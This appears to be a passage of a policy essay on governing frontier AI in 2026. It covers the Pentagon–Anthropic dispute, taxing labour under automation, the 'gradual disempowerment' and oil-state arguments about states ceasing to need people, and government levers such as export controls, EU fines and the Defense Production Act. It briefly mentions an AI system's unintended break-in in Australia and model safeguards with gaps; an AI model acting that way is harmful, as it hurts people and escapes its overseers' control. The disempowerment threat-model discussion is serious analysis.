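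A government that buys all its AI tools has less reason to employ people who could build or judge an alternative, and it struggles to hire them anyway. About half of the digital jobs the British civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

Governments have even fewer suppliers to choose from in cyberdefence, where they need the newest models because attackers may have them.

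### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the fullest account of the dispute, records that the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work while both restrictions were in force.

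In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their officers, not a software company, answer for what happens in a war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, supported this argument in court. Its lawyer Joel Thayer said that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

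Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. He also thought the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency can lawfully buy people's location records from data brokers, but until now it had too few analysts to follow millions of people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

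### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

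Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those already using them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally applied the label. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in a preliminary ruling that month that the government had never before used the label against an American company.

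Officials did not act as if they thought Anthropic was dangerous. The day after Hegseth signed the decision, his technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The military kept using Claude in the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, the model Anthropic was withholding from the public.

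### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington. Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law in her case concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. Anthropic could not reach or switch off a model after delivery, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had no legal basis, but Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

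The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the label because its judges did not want to manage the Pentagon's purchases of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The law in this case covers anyone who might manipulate a system. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would also train Claude to refuse tasks the military needed. The law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far, according to PJ Media's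 *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

The rulings don't contradict each other. The Pentagon may stop using Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it may not order the whole government and every contractor to shun the company because of its opinions. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so officials could apply the second ruling's reasoning to any of them. Seventeen former national security officials warned that companies cannot promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to the label, MeriTalk reports in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

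Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Michael still calls Anthropic a supply chain risk. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting on 3 December about the safety accord the company had signed in September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

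### Which side was stronger?

The Pentagon took longer than planned to drop a supplier it did not trust. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael admitted in September it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its own deadline. People familiar with the work told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including for operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Claude was built into Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said in the same report that such tools are "not just plug and play".

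Other accounts make the change sound easier. Michael said in September that Maven had moved to other models months earlier. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the change did not affect operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reason to play down the difficulty, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how much the military lost.

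Anthropic did not give in either. It claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. But on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic could refuse because it had private customers, which a weapons manufacturer that sold mainly to the Pentagon could not have done.

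The Pentagon never got Claude without restrictions, and it may not have got unrestricted models from anyone else. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These stated terms are close to what Anthropic wanted. Amodei told his staff in February that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", and the contracts' exact wording would show whether he was right.

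The government was the stronger side in this dispute, mainly because it could buy similar models elsewhere. It would have been much weaker if Anthropic had been a year ahead of its rivals. The administration's interest in Mythos suggests this, since it had called the company a threat but still wanted the one product that rivals could not yet match. The government also found it easier to stop a company from selling a model, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June, than to make a company supply what officials wanted. It did not use a law that might have forced Anthropic to do so.

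A company's contract terms, an official's ultimatum and two courts' interpretations of purchasing laws settled, as far as anyone did, whether AI may choose whom to kill or watch millions of Americans. Congress did not decide either question.

### Why states live on taxes on work

Wages are easy to tax because employers report them and send the tax to the government before workers are paid, and few workers move abroad to pay less. But companies can often report their profits in countries with lower taxes.

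Personal income tax and social security contributions each provide about a quarter of tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while taxes on company profits provide about 12 per cent. The US federal government relies even more on individual income tax and payroll taxes, which provided 84 per cent of its revenue in 2024, while corporate tax provided 11 per cent. These figures slightly overstate the share from work, because people also pay income tax on investments.

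Labour is also taxed more heavily than software. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 to 33 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. A company that replaces an employee with software therefore lowers both its own costs and the government's revenue.

Suppose a country has an income of 100. Workers receive 60 of it and pay 30 per cent in tax, which is 18. Owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15 per cent, which is 6. The government collects 24. If AI reduces the workers' share to 30, they pay 9, the owners pay 10.5 on their 70, and the government collects 19.5. For the government to collect 24 again at the same tax rates, national income has to grow by about 23 per cent.

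At ordinary growth of 2.5 per cent a year, that would take more than eight years. The government would then have only as much money as before, in a much richer country, and would still be short if the cost of nurses, teachers and pensions had risen with income. It could instead raise the tax on capital from 15 to 21.4 per cent, which would restore revenue to 24 without any growth.

The example assumes a much larger change than any on record. Workers' share of income in American business was usually above 60 per cent before 2001. It fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, but most of the fall came before ChatGPT's release. A drop to 30 per cent would require AI to replace people in most kinds of work, and many economists doubt this forecast.

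### How to replace the revenue

| Proposal | How it would raise money | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI sales, suggested by Amodei in 2025 | AI companies pay about 3 per cent of their revenue from AI use | It raises little at today's sales and makes useful services dearer |
| Robot tax, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders in 2025 | Large companies pay when machines replace workers | Officials can rarely tell which machine replaced whom |
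| Tax on compute | Owners of data centres pay for the computing power they run | Companies can build in another country, and medical research pays as much as automation does |
| Higher taxes on profits and capital | Owners pay rates closer to those on wages | Companies move profits abroad or invest less |
| Public ownership, proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman in 2021 | Large companies give a public fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year | A government that profits from AI companies has a reason to go easy on them |

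The AI industry is still small beside a national budget. At Anthropic's spring 2026 level of sales, the tax on AI sales would have raised less in a year than the federal government collects in two hours. A compute tax would reverse current policy, since many American states compete for data centres by exempting them from sales tax. Virginia gave up $928 million this way in its 2023 financial year.

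More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large companies' profits, to discourage companies from moving profits to low-tax countries. After the United States objected, the countries agreed in January 2026 to exempt American groups, which include the biggest AI companies, from the main parts of the tax.

The objection to public ownership already has a real example. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful AI chip to China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Officials' decisions about whether such sales endanger security would therefore also affect the government's income.

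In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to work best at first, because people who no longer earn wages still spend money if they have another income. If AI systems eventually produce most goods and also use most of them, for example to build more data centres, people's spending would become too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems' own activity.

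Ireland shows what can happen when a few companies pay much of a country's tax. In 2023 taxes on company profits provided more than a quarter of its tax revenue, and ten companies, many of them American, paid about half of that. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government valued its reputation among foreign companies more than the money, so it made sense for it to challenge the order in court, where it lost in 2024. A government that relied on three AI companies for a quarter of its revenue would be just as careful about offending one of them.

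### Would states still serve people they did not need?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over states without any AI system rebelling or anybody planning it. In their view, governments serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they need people's work, taxes and military service. Their argument about the state has six steps, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

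1. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. The tax figures support this strongly.
2. People can refuse to do these things, which gives them bargaining power, and states serve them partly for this reason. History offers some support. During the Vietnam War, most American states did not let people vote until they were 21, though the army could draft them at 18. Campaigners used the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote", and a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age in 1971.
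3. AI will do most of this work better or more cheaply than people. This is a forecast. So far even the effect on young people's first jobs is in dispute.
4. Competition will make states adopt AI even if they would prefer to keep people in charge. There is some early evidence, such as Michael's worry that soldiers would suffer if the Pentagon's only model fell behind the frontier.
5. States that need people less will serve them less. This is also a forecast, and the best evidence for it comes from countries that live on oil.
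6. Companies and the media will need people less as well, so nothing will correct the change, and people may never regain their influence. This is the most speculative step, because no society has gone through anything like it.

Powerful people do not always serve the interests of those they depend on. American slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved, but used violence to stop them from refusing to work. People gain bargaining power only if they can withhold something without being violently suppressed. AI could weaken that ability by doing the work of strikers and helping the police find the organisers.

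### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future state funded by AI with one funded by oil. A ruler who sells oil doesn't need educated, healthy taxpayers to pay for the army, so he has little reason to fund schools and hospitals. Equatorial Guinea found large oil reserves in the 1990s and became one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but most of its people stayed poor. The same president has ruled since 1979. Drago and Laine expect the owners of AI to face similar incentives, since their income would no longer depend on workers.

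Political scientists disagree about how much oil makes countries less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over many decades and did not find that they became less democratic as their oil income grew. In later work, Ross argued that the effect appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took over the oil companies and kept the profits. If he is right, AI's effect on democracy will depend more on who owns it than on how much it earns.

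Some oil states provide for their citizens. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. But when the emir suspended parliament in May 2024 for up to four years, citizens could not threaten to stop paying taxes. Kuwait's example suggests that people in a state funded by AI companies might live comfortably but have little say in government.

### Norway, pensioners and the vote

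Norway is the obvious counterexample. It found oil in 1969, remains one of the world's most democratic countries, and has saved much of the income in a fund worth around $2 trillion. It had strong courts, parties and unions before the oil arrived, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. Defenders of the oil comparison can reply that Norway has always needed its people, since the fund pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of government spending and taxpayers cover most of the rest. Norway is therefore good evidence about partial dependence on oil but weak evidence about a state that needs hardly any workers.

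Pensioners are a better counterexample, because they mostly don't work or fight and cost the state a lot. British governments have nevertheless promised since 2011 to raise the state pension every year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest. Older people vote in large numbers, and politicians want their votes. This is evidence that people can have power without being economically useful. But younger workers pay for the pensions, partly because they expect to be old themselves, and it is uncertain whether the owners of AI would be as willing to support people who will never work.

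If voting is enough to protect people, most of the argument about disempowerment fails, at least in democracies, because a majority could tax AI companies and share out the money however little anyone worked. Kulveit and colleagues answer that voting isn't enough by itself. Companies can influence what voters believe and which candidates have money, and an election works only if a ruler who loses accepts the result.

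Rulers often accept defeat because the people they rely on would otherwise stop obeying. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones between 1900 and 2006, partly because they persuaded more soldiers and officials to change sides. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the building where the elected Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, was holding out. The coup collapsed within days. An army of autonomous weapons would refuse such an order only if its developers had trained it to. The judges in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude because it might refuse the military.

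## What powers do governments still have over AI companies?

Governments have strong powers over what AI companies need, such as chips, land, electricity and customers, but weak powers over the models themselves. In June 2026 the American government used an export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market in a single evening. The other powers work more slowly, and officials have never used some of them against a frontier company.

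### Chips

Export controls on chips work because so few companies can make the product. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines it uses to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Nearly every stage uses American technology, and the United States claims the right to control foreign products made with it. A government that can direct three or four companies can therefore cut off a whole country. Officials can also trace chips by their serial numbers. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical product to trace.

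| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, and a year later the government restricted those too |
| January 2025 | Licences for advanced chips worldwide, with caps on what most countries could buy | The next administration never enforced the rule |
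| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China | The government relented in July |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad, and for chips sent to five more countries | The rule took effect on 19 November |

The January 2025 rule went furthest, because it also covered the parameters of some advanced closed models. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department formally withdrew it 18 months later, in the November 2026 rule.

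That newer rule targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and about 20 other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is low compared with the more than 16,000 H100s Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

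The controls have probably done more to limit how much AI China can run than how good its best models are. China has far less computing power than the United States, yet its open-weight models trail the American frontier by only months. Smuggling is part of the reason. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips. The United States has also wavered between denying China chips and selling them. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes President Trump as saying, on the day of the new rule, that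 selling less advanced chips "is a good thing, not a bad thing".

Export controls help the US government decide who abroad can build frontier models. They do not apply to chips that stay in the United States, so they give it no say over how OpenAI or Google uses a data centre in Texas.

### Is using a model an export?

The order that shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 applied the same law to the models themselves. It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m., and both models were off by midnight. Just Security, an American law journal, notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China.

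The legal difficulty is whether a foreigner who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had told cloud companies in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. The letter cited two provisions, one of which concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national in the world.

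An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, also doubts that the department had the authority, because people who use Fable never see its parameters or code. The government's best reply is that a rival could distill the model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay answers that export rules exempt ordinary compiled programs from a similar control, even though engineers can sometimes recover the original code from them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

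A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, before any court had much chance to decide. By then the government had obtained commitments in return. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, without any order, but objected to making such a process "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). For a few weeks, the United States had something close to a licensing system for frontier models, though it had no licensing law.

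Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps like the one in Fable 5, so the same standard would stop almost every new frontier model. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but the government never published a standard that would show otherwise.

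The power is also weakest over models whose parameters are made public, a step that cannot be undone. According to a LawAI memorandum on existing legal powers, software published without restrictions generally falls outside the export rules. A company that gives its parameters away therefore probably cannot receive a letter like Anthropic's, although one that sells access to a closed model can.

### Land and electricity

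A large data centre needs a site, planning permission and a grid connection, and local or state authorities control all three. In August 2026 Texas, one of the main states for new data centres, paused approvals for connecting them to its electricity grid. The pause held up projects waiting for a connection, whatever the company planned to do with its computers, but data centres already on the grid kept running. A 2025 Texas law goes slightly further by letting the grid operator cut off large new users when electricity runs short, but its purpose is to prevent blackouts rather than to control AI.

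Voters have since gone much further than officials. In the November 2026 elections they approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 places, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a Platformer article. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only require approval or change zoning rules. Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes a national ban and so has a reason to play down the results, but its count is easy to check.

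*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoria affecting about 45 per cent of planned American data-centre capacity. A federal moratorium is much less likely. The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) quotes an investment officer at the Swiss bank Lombard Odier who expects Trump would veto one immediately.

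Companies can respond to a local ban on data centres by building elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their electricity use, and by the time it resumed in 2022, many developers had moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor. A moratorium also leaves existing computing power in place. If new capacity became scarce, the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips could charge more for access to them, and new AI developers would find it harder to catch up. Local bans can protect a town from noise and higher electricity bills, but they are a poor way to make AI safer.

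### European fines and bans

The European Union has the clearest legal power over frontier models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, examine the model, order changes to it or order it off the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of $50 billion therefore risks a fine of at most $1.5 billion. OpenAI expects to spend that much on compute every 11 days in 2026, and Amazon spends it on buildings and equipment every two and a half days. A company might gain more than the fine by breaking the rules. If releasing a model one quarter early raised that quarter's sales by 12 per cent, the extra revenue would cover the maximum fine. This calculation ignores the cost of serving the extra customers and the damage to the company's reputation,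 but it shows that the fine alone is not a strong deterrent.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under this power by early December 2026. The power took effect only four months earlier, and European cases are slow. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under its digital services rules in December 2023 and issued its first fine, €120 million, two years later. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply with the rules.

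Collecting a fine can be harder than imposing it. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building a database of people's faces. Clearview has no office in the Netherlands and said that EU data protection law did not apply to it. DeepSeek later made the same argument to Italy's regulator. A frontier company with European customers and offices would find a fine harder to ignore.

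Banning a company from the market is a stronger threat than fining it. If our imaginary company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a ban would cost it $10 billion a year, nearly seven times the largest possible fine. But a ban would also take the model away from every European business that relies on it, so officials have good reason to impose one only in an extreme case.

### American regulators, prosecutors and states

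The United States has no federal AI regulator, but AI companies there still have to obey general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which would include a company claiming safeguards it did not have. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete customers' pictures and the facial recognition models it had trained on them without proper consent. Ordering a company to delete models is one of the few ways an American authority can undo something an AI company has done. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, its investigations often take years, and since the Supreme Court's June ruling the president can dismiss its commissioners.

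The Justice Department announced an AI task force on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend priorities, and advise on prosecutions and new legislation. Its founding memorandum names foreign states, international criminal groups and companies engaged in fraud as targets, and National Law Review (2026) describes protecting American AI technology as a central purpose. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening an AI investigation or bringing charges. According to National Law Review, this will probably slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another office to approach. The task force also absorbs an earlier one, set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.

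US states have passed more specific rules than the federal government. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its reporting law, and New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so these laws rely mostly on publicity and companies' wish to avoid court. Illinois has focused on particular uses of AI. It bans AI from providing therapy on its own, with fines of up to $10,000, and since January 2026 it has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate.

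State officials won more concessions from OpenAI by using charity law, which is much older. OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 they let it reorganise its business as a for-profit corporation only after it accepted conditions, including that a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation can stop the release of a model. Neither attorney general can use this power against Google or Anthropic, which were never charities. The committee's decisions also depend on people appointed by OpenAI's own foundation.

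### Compulsion and ownership

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, gives the president four powers relevant to AI companies. LawAI considers it the most promising existing law.

- **Information.** The government can demand records from companies by regulation or subpoena. This was the basis of the Biden order that Trump revoked, and officials began using it to collect developers' safety test results in January 2024.
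- **Priority.** The government can make a company fill its orders before anyone else's. During the COVID-19 pandemic officials used this power to get masks and ventilators.
- **Allocation.** The president can direct who receives scarce materials and services. In theory he could give chips only to companies that met safety conditions. Nobody has used this power since the end of the Cold War, and LawAI thinks such a use would be unprecedented and is unlikely.
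- **Agreements.** Companies that make a voluntary agreement with the president's approval get a defence against antitrust suits. Frontier companies could use this to agree on a pause or a slower pace of development, which they might otherwise fear a court would treat as a cartel.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025. It is also doubtful that a priority order could force a company to change its model. The government can require a factory to deliver its masks first, but making a company retrain Claude to accept tasks it refuses would mean ordering a different product.

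LawAI concludes that existing laws cannot provide a full licensing system, in which companies would need permission to train or release a frontier model. Congress would have to create such a system, as it did for nuclear reactors in 1954.

A president cannot nationalise an AI company on his own authority either. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so without Congress. Congress could authorise a takeover, as it did for the railways. The federal government ran them from the end of 1917 until 1920 and paid their owners rent. The Constitution requires fair compensation, which would be enormous for a company like Anthropic, given its record stock market listing.

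A smaller public stake is legally easier when the company agrees. In August 2025 the American government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In June 2025 it had taken a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of allowing a Japanese company to buy it. That share lets the president veto plant closures and a move of the headquarters. Both companies needed something from the government, and a frontier AI company that needed export licences or land for data centres might have to accept a golden share too.

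### A new task force and a new Congress

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new* (2026). It has 120 days to report, so its report is due at the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

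The Force cannot itself fine or inspect a company. Its report could still matter, because the Force is reportedly chartered to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. For now the administration relies on voluntary measures. In September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from the more active scrutiny of June.

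Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists their immediate gains as investigations, influence over spending and the ability to block the president's nominees. Committees can subpoena a company's documents and question its executives under oath. Since no American authority has a right to inspect frontier AI companies, this may be the most useful power the new majority can use without the president's agreement. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five companies to voluntarily report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

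Passing laws will be harder. Hashim's early count gave the Democrats as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. AI laws will therefore need some Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature. Hashim still expects a bill on frontier models to pass in early 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) calls gridlock a real possibility and rates measures both parties support, such as children's online safety and chip export controls, as the most likely to pass.

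Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. It would cover break-ins like the one in Australia, which apparently nobody at OpenAI intended. Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent audits before release and mandatory reports of incidents. The elections also make Congress much less likely to override state AI laws, so California's and New York's rules should survive unless the Justice Department defeats them in court.

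Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, warns that Congress may fail to regulate AI, as it failed to regulate social media. Many members wanted to regulate it after the 2016 election, but Congress passed no meaningful law, and judges and juries did most of the regulating instead.

### China's more direct levers

The Chinese government can do several things that American and European officials cannot. Since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a generative AI service to the public. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, beginning with content that undermines the socialist system, and requires tests of whether the model refuses forbidden questions. The state also owns golden shares, such as the 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary that a state investor bought in 2021, gaining a seat on its board.

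Chinese officials can also move fast. In November 2020, shortly after the entrepreneur Jack Ma had criticised financial regulators, they stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share sale in history at the time. Five months later they fined his other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), equal to 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019. The European maximum of 3 per cent is not far below this, but Alibaba accepted its fine within hours, while American companies usually spend years fighting theirs in court.

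These powers have worked well for controlling what chatbots tell the public, but less well for other purposes. The campaign against technology companies frightened investors so badly that the government began to reassure them in 2022 and 2023. Government orders could not produce better chips either. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, at the authorities' urging, and had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated failures.

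Like European rules, the assessments also fail to cover models that a company uses only internally. Beijing, like Washington, cannot recall a model's parameters once a company has published them. Chinese companies have published little that compares with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders cannot tell whether closer state control has prevented such accidents in China or only kept them secret.

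### Which levers are missing and which are unused

Some of these powers do not exist in law, and others exist but officials have not used them or have given them up.

| Power | Position in December 2026 | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission required before release | Missing in the United States and the EU | Legislatures |
| A right to inspect internal models and records | Missing in the United States, and limited in the EU to models on its market | Legislatures |
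| Clear authority to suspend a closed model | Doubtful in the United States, where officials stretched export law once | Congress or the courts |
| Recall of published parameters | Missing everywhere | Nobody, in practice |
| Fines and withdrawal orders for general-purpose models | Apparently unused in the EU | The Commission |
| Collecting safety data under emergency production law | Used in 2024 and dropped in 2025 | The president, while the act is in force |
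| Antitrust protection for an agreed slowdown | Unused | The president and the companies |
| Worldwide caps on chip exports | Written but never enforced | The president |

Most of the powers that governments have but haven't used need a decision by one executive, which could come within days of a disaster. The June order took effect in under seven hours. The powers they lack need legislation, and the two most important, requiring permission before release and a right to inspect, would reveal what is happening inside companies before anything went wrong. Chesterman finds a similar gap internationally, where no agreed red line forbids building AI that people could not control or contain.

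It would be hard for one country to require licences alone, because developers could move abroad or fall behind foreign rivals. But a right to inspect would cost companies little, so the United States could adopt one for the frontier companies on its territory without waiting for China or the European Union.

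## What can companies and civil society do that governments cannot?

AI companies can watch a model during training and stop it within minutes, which no government can yet do. Customers, insurers, unions and independent researchers can pressure those companies without waiting for a new law. But none of them can easily make a company stay careful while its rivals race ahead. Anthropic cited this problem when it dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026. Seven months later, six companies made new promises at the White House, with no penalty for breaking them.

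### RAND's three roles

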